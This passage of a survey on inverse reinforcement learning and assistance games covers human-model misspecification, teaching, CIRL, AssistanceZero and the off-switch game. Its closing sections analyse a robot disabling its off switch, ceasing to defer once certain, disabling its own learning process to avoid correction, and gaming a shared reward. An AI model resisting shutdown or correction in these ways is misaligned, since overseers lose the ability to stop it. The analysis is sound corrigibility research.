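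In all these simulations, the researchers chose how the person learned, but later methods try to infer it. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022) describes a model in which a decision-maker's policy can change in ways that aren't fixed in advance, and applies it to decisions about accepting livers for transplant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) proposes estimating how an agent's policy changes from step to step and inferring its reward from those changes.

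### How much a wrong model costs

Every human model is somewhat wrong, so these methods are worth the effort only if a better model leads to a better reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one theorem suggesting that a better model may not do this and another suggesting that it will.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the error in the model of the person. It is zero when the model gives every action its true probability, and it grows as the model gives less probability to things the person often does. The negative theorem concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as the setting of a dial. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any divergence above zero, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that divergence, but for whom the squared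 error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

The proof gives this person a quirk at exactly the actions in the data. Suppose an owner sets a robot's speed on a dial from 0 to 1. The owner prefers slow robots but is oddly drawn to a sliver one millionth wide at the top of the dial, where the probability density is 1,000, compared with about 1 elsewhere. The owner picks a setting in the sliver only once in a thousand times, so a model that leaves out the quirk has a divergence of only about 0.006. But if the one recorded setting lies in the sliver, the robot infers that the owner likes speed. That setting also counts as the owner's most likely one, because the density is highest there.

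The positive theorem limits the average error over all the data the person might produce:

average of ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) · average KL divergence

θ is the list of the reward function's weights. The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to those weights, and it must be above zero for both the person and the model. This condition, strong log-concavity, rules out sudden quirks like the one on the dial. It also means that once an action starts to become less likely as a weight rises, raising the weight further cannot make it more likely again. If c = 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves that limit.

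Both theorems can be true because they make different assumptions about the person and the data. The negative theorem uses a person whose quirk is tailored to a particular set of demonstrations, which that person would hardly ever produce. The positive theorem doesn't allow such tailoring and weights each dataset by how often it occurs, so the average error can be small even when the error on a rare dataset is very large.

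The condition can fail without an adversary. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares where moving up is best if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The theorem also assumes that the data would identify the true reward function if the model were right, so it does not cover potential shaping or the ambiguity between planner and reward.

The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues extend it to people who misjudge how the world responds. In that case, the divergence is at most the size of the misjudgement multiplied by 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)². With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and γ = 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the multiplier is 100,000. Such a bound shows that the error must eventually vanish as the model improves, but a designer can learn little from it about any model they are likely to have.

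The experiments are therefore better evidence about ordinary mistakes. On three grids, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game, many of whom misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. They trained a policy to imitate these players and mixed it with a near-optimal one in varying proportions to produce human models of varying accuracy. Models closer to the imitation policy gave more accurate estimates of where the players were trying to land.

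This supports work on better models, but it tests an easy kind of improvement. Each step moved the model directly towards the imitated players, and only the pad's position had to be inferred. A designer who corrects one bias and leaves another alone may not move the model so directly towards the person. The designer also can't check the theorem's main condition by watching the person, because it concerns how they would act if they wanted something else. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward function without knowing it.

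## Whether the teacher knows that someone is learning

Most of the models so far, including those that allow for mistakes, describe a person who acts as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who knows that a robot is learning also has to consider what the robot will conclude from each action. A literal teacher does whatever is best for the task, apart from occasional errors. A pedagogic teacher also acts to be understood, and may do the task less well to make a point clearer. Other people change their behaviour to avoid being understood.

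### A game in which only the person knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes teaching and learning as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. The person knows θ, a parameter that represents what they want. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ, and both players know those probabilities. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

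The robot's aim is to serve the person's wants, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them rather than to want coffee itself. The person and the robot both get more reward if the robot learns θ, so the person doesn't have to be instructed to teach, nor the robot to learn.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The players can therefore ignore the rest of the history, which makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games in general, though it can still be very hard. The solution assumes that the players can agree on their policies in advance, which a person and a new robot cannot do.

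In the version closest to IRL, the person acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. The demonstration-by-expert assumption says that the person takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores how it affects the robot's belief. If the person does this, the robot's best response is standard IRL. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to prove that the person's best response to a robot that uses IRL is not always an expert demonstration.

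### Paperclips and staples

A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The person makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot's best policy is to act as though θ were equal to the average value of θ under its belief.

Without a demonstration, that average is 0.5. Making 50 of each item is then worth 50, and making 90 of one item is worth 45, so the robot makes 50 of each.

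An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 90 × (1 − 0.25) = 67.5. The calculation for paperclips is the same.

If θ is 0.49, an expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

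In general, two staples from the person lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The second total is higher once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, two paperclips become the better choice above 51/92, or about 0.554. The person's best policy is therefore to make one of each whenever θ lies between these limits. The robot's best response to each demonstration stays the same, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The robot's output is then worth, on average,

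2 · ∫ 90(1 − θ) dθ + (10/92) · 50 = 62.34 + 5.43 = 67.78

where the integral runs from 0 to 41/92. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each for values between 4/9 and 5/9, which is almost the same range.

| What the robot has to go on | Average value of its output |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 50 |
| An expert demonstration | 67.5 |
| The best demonstration for teaching | 67.7776 |
| The true value of θ | 67.7778 |

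The expert demonstration leaves a gap of only 0.28, and teaching closes nearly all of it. The person departs from the expert's policy in about 11% of cases, and in those cases the robot's output improves by about 2.6 on average. The theorem shows that expert demonstrations can fall short of the best ones, but this example gives no reason to expect a large shortfall.

### Demonstrations designed to inform

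Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone, using maximum-entropy IRL to infer which areas were valuable. The instructive demonstrator chose the trajectory τ that maximised

θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

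The first term is the reward of the demonstration. In the second, φ(τ) counts the features along the trajectory, and φ_θ is the average count the robot would expect from someone with reward weights θ. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to bring the two counts closer.

An expert went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In the illustrated example, the instructive demonstrator visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward settings, with either 3 or 10 features, robots that learned from instructive demonstrations had lower regret than those that learned from expert ones, and they inferred reward functions closer to the true ones.

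Instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed a moderately reliable demonstrator. If the robot assumes a perfect demonstrator, many reward functions lead to the same best path, so the demonstrator can't show the robot which one is correct.

Real people cannot calculate what an algorithm will infer, but they adapt their demonstrations anyway. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, model a person who is showing a task with the formula

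P(trajectory | reward) ∝ P(reward | trajectory)^α

The right-hand side contains the belief of an observer who takes the demonstration literally, and α sets how strongly the person favours informative trajectories. In one experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some were only doing the task and earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others were showing, and earned a bonus if a partner who saw their moves did well. Going right first on the way to the upper right corner is ambiguous, because it could also be the start of a trip to the lower right. On the goals where the model predicted a difference, the showing group took the clearer path in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

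In a second experiment, with 58 people, each of three tile colours was either harmless or carried a two-point penalty. People who were showing crossed more of the harmless colours and often went back and forth over them, returning to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were doing. They still won as many points. A standard IRL algorithm, which does not account for any intent to teach, recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing.

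The researchers made inference easier by not letting the algorithm assign a positive reward to any coloured tile. It therefore could not infer that people who went back and forth over a tile enjoyed being there, a mistake that a robot without this restriction might make.

People also teach when they give rewards instead of demonstrations. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews experiments in which people gave a beginner a high reward for a moderately good move, but an expert a low or negative reward for the same move. These rewards are inconsistent if the learner treats them as the value of the move, but they make sense as signals of whether the learner is heading in the right direction.

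### Misjudging the teacher

A robot can try to learn more from a pedagogic teacher by considering their intentions, but it then risks mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes a literal teacher, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes a pedagogic one.

Their example about walking on grass also works with the coffee robot's rug. Suppose one route crosses the rug and another, equally quick, crosses bare floor. An owner who cares about the rug always takes the floor. A literal owner who doesn't care takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic owner who doesn't care always crosses the rug to show that it is allowed. When the owner takes the floor, a robot that assumes the owner is literal raises its probability that the rug matters from 0.50 to 0.67, while one that assumes the owner is pedagogic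 raises it to 1.

On a later errand, the only quick route crosses the rug. The robot scores 1 if it drives across when the owner does not mind or takes the long way when the owner does. The wrong choice scores 0. The robot can also roll up the rug first, which scores 0.8 with either owner. After seeing the owner choose the floor, the literal robot rolls up the rug and the pedagogic robot takes the long way. The table shows the average score if half of all owners care about the rug.

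| | Literal teacher | Pedagogic teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations come in this order, possibly with ties, in every game where both players receive the same payoff:

- The pedagogic robot is the best reply to a pedagogic teacher, so with such a teacher it does at least as well as the literal robot.
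- The pedagogic teacher adapts to the literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a pedagogic teacher as with a literal one.
- The literal robot is the best reply to a literal teacher, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help.

Mistaking a literal teacher for a pedagogic one is therefore always at least as bad as the reverse. But which robot to build also depends on how common each kind of teacher is. In the rug example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than half of all owners are teaching.

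Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations collected by Ho and colleagues, and the results did not match the proven order. The literal robot identified the reward function more often even when people were trying to teach, although the difference for that group was not statistically significant.

One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach fits the model of a pedagogic teacher. It fitted only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

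A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example, restated here using the coffee errand. People in a hurry give three demonstrations, crossing the rug in two and going round it in one. People who care about the rug give six, going round it in two and staying put in four. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second is identical except that it swaps the probabilities of going round and staying put for people who care about the rug.

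The first model makes the nine actions four times as probable as the second does. But only going round is ambiguous, because under both models every other action fits just one kind of person. For the three people who went round, the first model gives the correct preferences a joint probability of 0.125, and the second gives them 0.148. The second model predicts the actions less well but infers these preferences better, because its error offsets the robot's mistake of starting from even odds when twice as many of the demonstrations come from people who care about the rug as from people who don't.

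### When one action can settle the matter

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for the pedagogic robot because a literal one can leave people unable to get what they want. In their example, one block is stacked on another. The person wants either two more blocks beside them (plan A) or one beside them and one on top (plan B). The person places one block and the robot places the other.

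Under plan A, the person has to put their block beside the stack. Under plan B, either position will do, so a literal teacher chooses each half the time. If the robot's initial belief in plan A is b, then after a block beside the stack it becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Even a person who never errs cannot raise the belief further. If b is 0.2, it reaches only 0.33, and the robot completes plan B. Putting the first block on top does not help a person who wants plan A either, because that block is already in the wrong place. When b is below one third, no move by that person leads to plan A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in this situation, meaning that the person cannot redirect it.

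A pedagogic robot expects people who want plan B to put their block on top, since that makes the plan obvious. It therefore takes a block beside the stack as a sure sign of plan A, whatever its initial belief. Both first moves are equally good for plan B, so signaling it doesn't worsen the result. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has its own signal and no signal worsens the result, one round of this reasoning lets the person and robot do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

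The theory assumes that a person acts on even the smallest advantage, and the advantage of choosing the top position can be very small. It exists only because a literal robot might misplace the last block, and is more likely to do so when it is unsure of the plan. Suppose b is 0.2, and each block is worth 1 in the right place and −1 in the wrong one. Someone who wants plan B gains 0.44 by choosing the top if the literal robot's choices have a β of 1, but only 0.003 if they have a β of 10.

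In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. That control helps only people who signal. If 20% of people want plan A, the literal robot always builds plan B and is right 80% of the time. The pedagogic robot is right every time if people signal, but only 60% of the time if they act literally, because half of those who want plan B put their block beside the stack, which leads the robot to build plan A. The researchers tested their method on this example with a mathematical model of the person, so they did not measure how many real people would signal.

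### Steering what a system learns

People who know that a system is learning from them may try to get better results from it rather than show it their true preferences. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, asked 750 people to listen to songs on a music player that the researchers had built. They told some participants that its algorithm learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it learned from how long they listened. The first group used the two buttons 11.7 times on average and the second group 6.4 times, although the player worked the same way for both.

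The researchers also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. On average, these people pressed the buttons 3.6 more times than the rest, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones. A system that assumes people respond to every song they like will infer that they dislike these songs.

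Training an AI can also change how the trainer behaves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People who believed that their answers would train an AI to make proposals changed those answers to teach it to be fair, even when they could not benefit directly. They kept answering this way in a later session, after being told that their answers would no longer train anything. Data collected after the training phase would therefore not have shown their ordinary behaviour either.

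Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note in *Opting In?* that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to tell people about AI training and ask for their consent. The disclosure may change how people behave, and those who consent may differ from those who refuse.

### Hiding preferences from an observer

A person who wants to hide a preference can do the opposite of the pedagogic teacher and choose actions that mislead the observer. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) presents such a strategy for a radar, which conceals its objective from a hostile target by deliberately making slightly worse choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a masking coefficient, η, that controls the trade-off between concealment and performance. The observer tests which objectives could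 explain the choices, and the true objective normally passes with some margin. At η = 0 the margin is unchanged, and at η = 1 it shrinks to zero, so the true objective only just passes.

An observer faces a harder problem if it does not know how much the person minds being watched. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, give the example of Alice, who likes political blog *a* best but reads blog *b* because she does not want an observer to learn her views. Alice is fully rational and cares about both which blog she reads and which preferences her choice seems to reveal. She always prefers to reveal less, and her ranking of the blogs does not depend on what the observer learns.

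Cummings and colleagues prove that even under these conditions, any set of choices is compatible with any ranking of the blogs. Each choice from each menu reveals a different set of comparisons, so the observer can always explain a choice by supposing that Alice would have minded the alternatives more. The observer therefore learns nothing about her ranking, even if it designs the menus. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards has a similar conclusion, but it relies on the possibility that the person is irrational, while this result needs only a concern for privacy. The result also holds if Alice expects the observer to allow for that concern.

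Inference becomes possible again with a more specific assumption about privacy. In the additive model that Cummings and colleagues propose, the value of choosing x from a menu is

u(x) − Σ v(x, y)

Here u(x) is how much Alice likes x, and v(x, y) is how much she minds revealing that she prefers x to y. The sum runs over every option y that she turns down.

Suppose blog *a* is worth 3 to Alice, *b* is worth 2 and *c* is worth 1. Choosing *a* subtracts 1 for each blog she turns down, choosing *b* subtracts 0.25 for each, and choosing *c* subtracts nothing. She picks *a* when only *a* and *b* are available, because 3 − 1 = 2 exceeds 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. When *c* is also available, *a* gives her 3 − 2 = 1 and *b* gives her 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so she switches to *b*. Ordinary revealed preference cannot explain the switch. With the additive model, an observer can infer from it that Alice minds revealing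 that she prefers *a* to *c* more than she minds revealing that she prefers *b* to *c*.

Some patterns of choice would refute the model. For example, further switches might imply that she minds revealing *b* over *c* more than *d* over *c*, and *d* over *c* more than *a* over *c*. Together with the first switch, these comparisons would form a circle, which is impossible under the model. Cummings and colleagues also give a complete test, but the number of inequalities it needs grows so fast with the number of options that they recommend looking for circles instead.

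Even if Alice's choices pass the test, they may not reveal which blog she likes best. Her two choices above would also fit someone who prefers *b* to *a* but strongly dislikes being seen choosing it over *a*. To rule this out, an observer needs further choices, outside knowledge of what she finds embarrassing, or a record of what she reads when she thinks nobody is watching. Cummings and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies and intelligence agencies dislike discussing their monitoring openly.

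## Acting with and without a human to ask

All the methods so far produce a belief about what a person wants. How a robot should act on that belief depends on whether it can still learn. Some robots learn first and then act alone, while others act with someone nearby who can answer a question, correct them or switch them off.

### Acting on the average estimate

In the office supplies game, the robot gets no more evidence once the person has finished their demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this position should maximise its average estimate of the reward. It multiplies each possible reward function by its probability, adds up the results and treats the sum as the true reward function. This works because rewards add up along a trajectory, so for any policy

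average over r of (total reward under r) = total reward under (average of r)

The robot cannot adapt its behaviour to whether the rug matters, because nothing it will see depends on whether it does. Its uncertainty affects its behaviour only through the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. If it considers every value of a paperclip from 0 to 1/3 equally likely, it acts exactly like a robot that knows the value is 1/6.

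In the coffee example, let p be the probability that the rug matters. The expected reward is 2(1 − p) for crossing the rug, 1 + p for going round it, and p for staying put. The robot therefore crosses if p is below 1/3 and otherwise goes round. After one demonstration of going round, p is 0.73 and the robot's expected reward is 1.73.

If the robot could first ask the owner and get a true answer, it would earn 2 either way. A robot that acts alone therefore earns an average of 0.27 less when p is 0.73, 0.50 less when p is 0.50, and 0.67 less when p is 1/3, where it is least sure what to do.

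Rohin Shah, who led the study of the robot and the intact vase, mentioned on the podcast TalkRL that a more cautious robot can maximise the worst-case reward, or the fifth percentile, instead of the average. The worst case is 0 for crossing, 1 for going round and 0 for staying put, so a robot using the worst-case rule always goes round, even if it is 99% sure that the owner is in a hurry. This protects the rug, but the robot still doesn't find out what the owner wants.

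### Learning while helping

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two designs. In reward learning, one part of the system estimates what the person wants and another part acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single process does both. It treats the true reward function as something only the person knows, and gathers information about it when that would help. Standard IRL is a form of reward learning, because the person demonstrates the task in one episode and the robot acts in another.

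Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies use the same crust. An assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie. A reward learner cannot form this plan because its planning component has no action for asking a question.

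Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right pie is worth 3 on time and 2 late, the wrong pie is worth 0, and each filling is equally likely. Guessing is worth 1 on average, waiting for Alice before starting is worth 2, and making the crust first and then asking is worth 3.

Shah described two other advantages on TalkRL. An assistive robot can ask only questions that bear on what it is likely to do. A reward learner trying to learn the whole reward function may ask when Alice eats dinner, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if Martians landed. An assistive robot can also learn from what people do while it is helping them. If it is loading the dishwasher and sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch her bake the whole pie and help next time.

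Some researchers had suggested alternating between the learning and acting parts every ten steps. Shah argues that this does not work, because the two parts still do not share information. During its ten steps, the acting part plans as if the current estimate were final, so it has no reason to leave the pie unfilled until Alice can answer. If assistance has only one phase of communication followed by one phase of action, it is equivalent to the design with separate learning and acting parts.

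In simulations reported in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant that recommended actions and left the decision to the person did significantly better than systems that first elicited a reward function and then took over the task. It did even better when it inferred and allowed for the person's biases.

The main argument against assistance is that it takes a lot of computation. The robot has to keep a probability for every possible reward function, update these probabilities as it watches, and plan for every answer it might get. Shah said his paper describes what an ideal assistant would do and leaves open how to build one.

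In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games, where the person acts first in each round and the assistant responds. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions per player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The algorithms avoid searching all of them, and over many rounds the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

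The guarantee holds only if the person follows an algorithm too. Preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to earlier rounds, so the guarantee does not cover someone whose tastes change because of the assistant's help.

### An assistant that builds houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gave up such guarantees and trained an assistant for a much larger game. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain 1 point for every correct change and lose 1 point for every incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20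 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant it trained learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong. The shared reward also depended on what the person did, so it was a poor signal of which of the assistant's own actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself.

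AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. From the history of the game, AssistanceZero's network produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take,
- an estimate of the reward still to come,
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house,
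- and a probability for each action the person might take next.

AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules of the game and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither the person's goal nor what the person will do, so AssistanceZero searches using a neural network's predictions of rewards and the person's actions.

The researchers also needed a simulated person to train the assistant with. They compared several models of human behavior with recordings of five people building houses. A model that approximated Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions poorly and finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but finished 9%, probably because small errors accumulated. The model they chose combined imitation with planning and finished 26%.

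The table compares the resulting assistant with two others. One predicts what a person building alone would do next, much as an autocomplete tool does. The other was also trained to imitate an expert human assistant. The first two columns of results come from games with the simulated person, and the last from a study with real people.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Helpfulness rating from real people (1 to 5) |
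|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. No one had programmed this response. Breaking a block is evidence about the blueprint, and the assistant could use it immediately because it was still working on the house.

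The study shows that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, although the goals were all of one kind. It did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a two-player game. The person also knew the blueprint exactly, so the study did not test how the assistant would help someone still deciding what to build.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a task, and another would judge from the full task description whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation rather than on a single reply. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would know more than the judges in the CUDA example. The approach depends on how well the simulated user resembles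 real ones and how often the judge is right.

OpenAI takes a related view of instructions in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and an instruction is usually the clearest evidence of those values.

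### The off-switch game

An assistant that can still learn from people may also have a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* examines this with a robot that has three options. It can act at once, which may involve disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, deferring is worth

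0.6 · (1 − ε) − 0.4 · ε = 0.6 − ε

Deferring is therefore the best option only if ε is below 0.4. If the person never errs, deferring is worth 0.6, because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
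| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 − ε | ε is below 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 − ε | ε is below 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 − ε | ε is below 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 − ε | ε is below 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − ε | never |

In each row, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The paper proves that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

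If an action is worth +1 or −1, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 makes the wrong decision 27% of the time, so the robot defers to them until it is 73% sure that the action is good. If the action is worth +3 or −3, the same person is wrong only 5% of the time, and the robot defers until it is 95% sure. In this model, people therefore keep more control when the stakes are higher. That would not hold for a high-stakes decision that the person finds hard to understand.

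The robot defers because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth to them. If the switch went off at random, deferring would be worth some average of acting and switching off, which cannot beat the better of the two. The paper also argues that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off, because there is little uncertainty about what the car should do and the child cannot judge its driving.

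In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) criticise the original for modelling the person as an irrational player and for calculating the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions about its beliefs and the person's errors. The example above avoids those assumptions by using two possible values and a fixed error rate, but it still assumes that the robot knows the error rate.

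It also assumes that somebody is there to respond. Suppose a person with ε = 0.1 sees the robot's announcement with probability q. If the robot waits for a yes, deferring is worth 0.5 · q, which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.4. If the robot goes ahead unless someone objects, deferring is worth 0.2 + 0.3 · q, which beats acting at once whenever q is above 0. By the robot's own estimate, the second rule is better than the first whenever q is below 1. But under the second rule, when nobody is looking, the robot carries out an action that has a 40% chance of being harmful.

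### When the robot is sure

A common objection to this approach is that a robot stops deferring once it is sure of its estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. *The Off-Switch Game* proves the part about certainty, showing that a robot sure of what the person wants should defer only if the person is perfectly rational.

One reply is that a robot that is certain and right doesn't need an off switch. The paper adds that even such a robot may not know something the person knows, for example that someone has just waxed the floor. The robot then cannot be certain that its action is good, and it has a reason to defer as long as it realises that it may be missing something.

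Neither point helps if the robot is certain and wrong, which a wrong human model can easily cause. *Corrections and the supervisor they assume* showed this with a robot that crosses the rug five times while its owner is away. Because the robot wrongly assumes the owner is watching, it puts the probability that the rug matters at only 0.003. If crossing is worth +1 or −1, it will defer only to someone who errs less than 0.3% of the time. Even if the owner comes home and manages to stop it, the probability rises only to about 0.02, and the robot still regards crossing as right. The error thus removes the robot's reason to keep the off switch, which was meant to protect the owner from such errors.

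A robot that follows Bayes' rule becomes more confident as evidence accumulates, so designers could keep it permanently uncertain only by making it ignore evidence or doubt something that evidence cannot settle. Not every doubt of the second kind would help. *What observed behaviour alone can show* described a robot that could never be more than 90% sure of what a person wanted, because the person might want the opposite and always choose badly. The person would press the switch in the same cases under either explanation, so the robot could not learn from their decision which one is true. This doubt therefore gives it no reason to wait for that decision.

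In a design that keeps updating its estimate but always plans with the current one, a plan to disable the learning process would also score well, because it would prevent later changes that look like mistakes by the current estimate. An assistive robot avoids this in principle, since it expects to do better after learning more. Shah considers reward uncertainty helpful but not sufficient, and is slightly more optimistic about training systems directly to accept correction. Another suggestion is to penalise tampering with the learning process so heavily that no gain could outweigh the penalty, though the system would then need a reliable way to recognise tampering.

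### Keeping a system on course

The off-switch game concerns a single action. Over longer periods, a system that acts alone needs a much better estimate of what people want. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a researcher's essay, describes a simple plan people discussed in the 2010s: apply IRL to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, then train an AI to maximise it. People saw many problems with this plan at the time, and assistance games were a response to some of them.

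Shah's argument against relying on such a plan comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as vehicles. Someone programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors would have to predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car. Small errors would add up, and a car one degree off course would be almost 9 km from its route after 500 km. For any given plan, there is usually some disturbance that would defeat it. Sensors let the car correct each error as it appears, and for many such tasks engineers can prove that it will arrive safely despite any disturbance up to a certain size.

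If nobody will correct the system later, the values it infers have to give the right answer in every situation that could arise, including ones created by technology nobody has thought of yet. If people can keep giving feedback, the values only have to be good enough to keep the system on course until the next correction.

Shah also noted two limits of the comparison to a driver. A driver knows the destination, but people often do not know what they want in the long run, so someone also has to look after the process by which they find out. And a very capable system might need answers to questions that people cannot understand, though Shah expects AI tools to help people with these.

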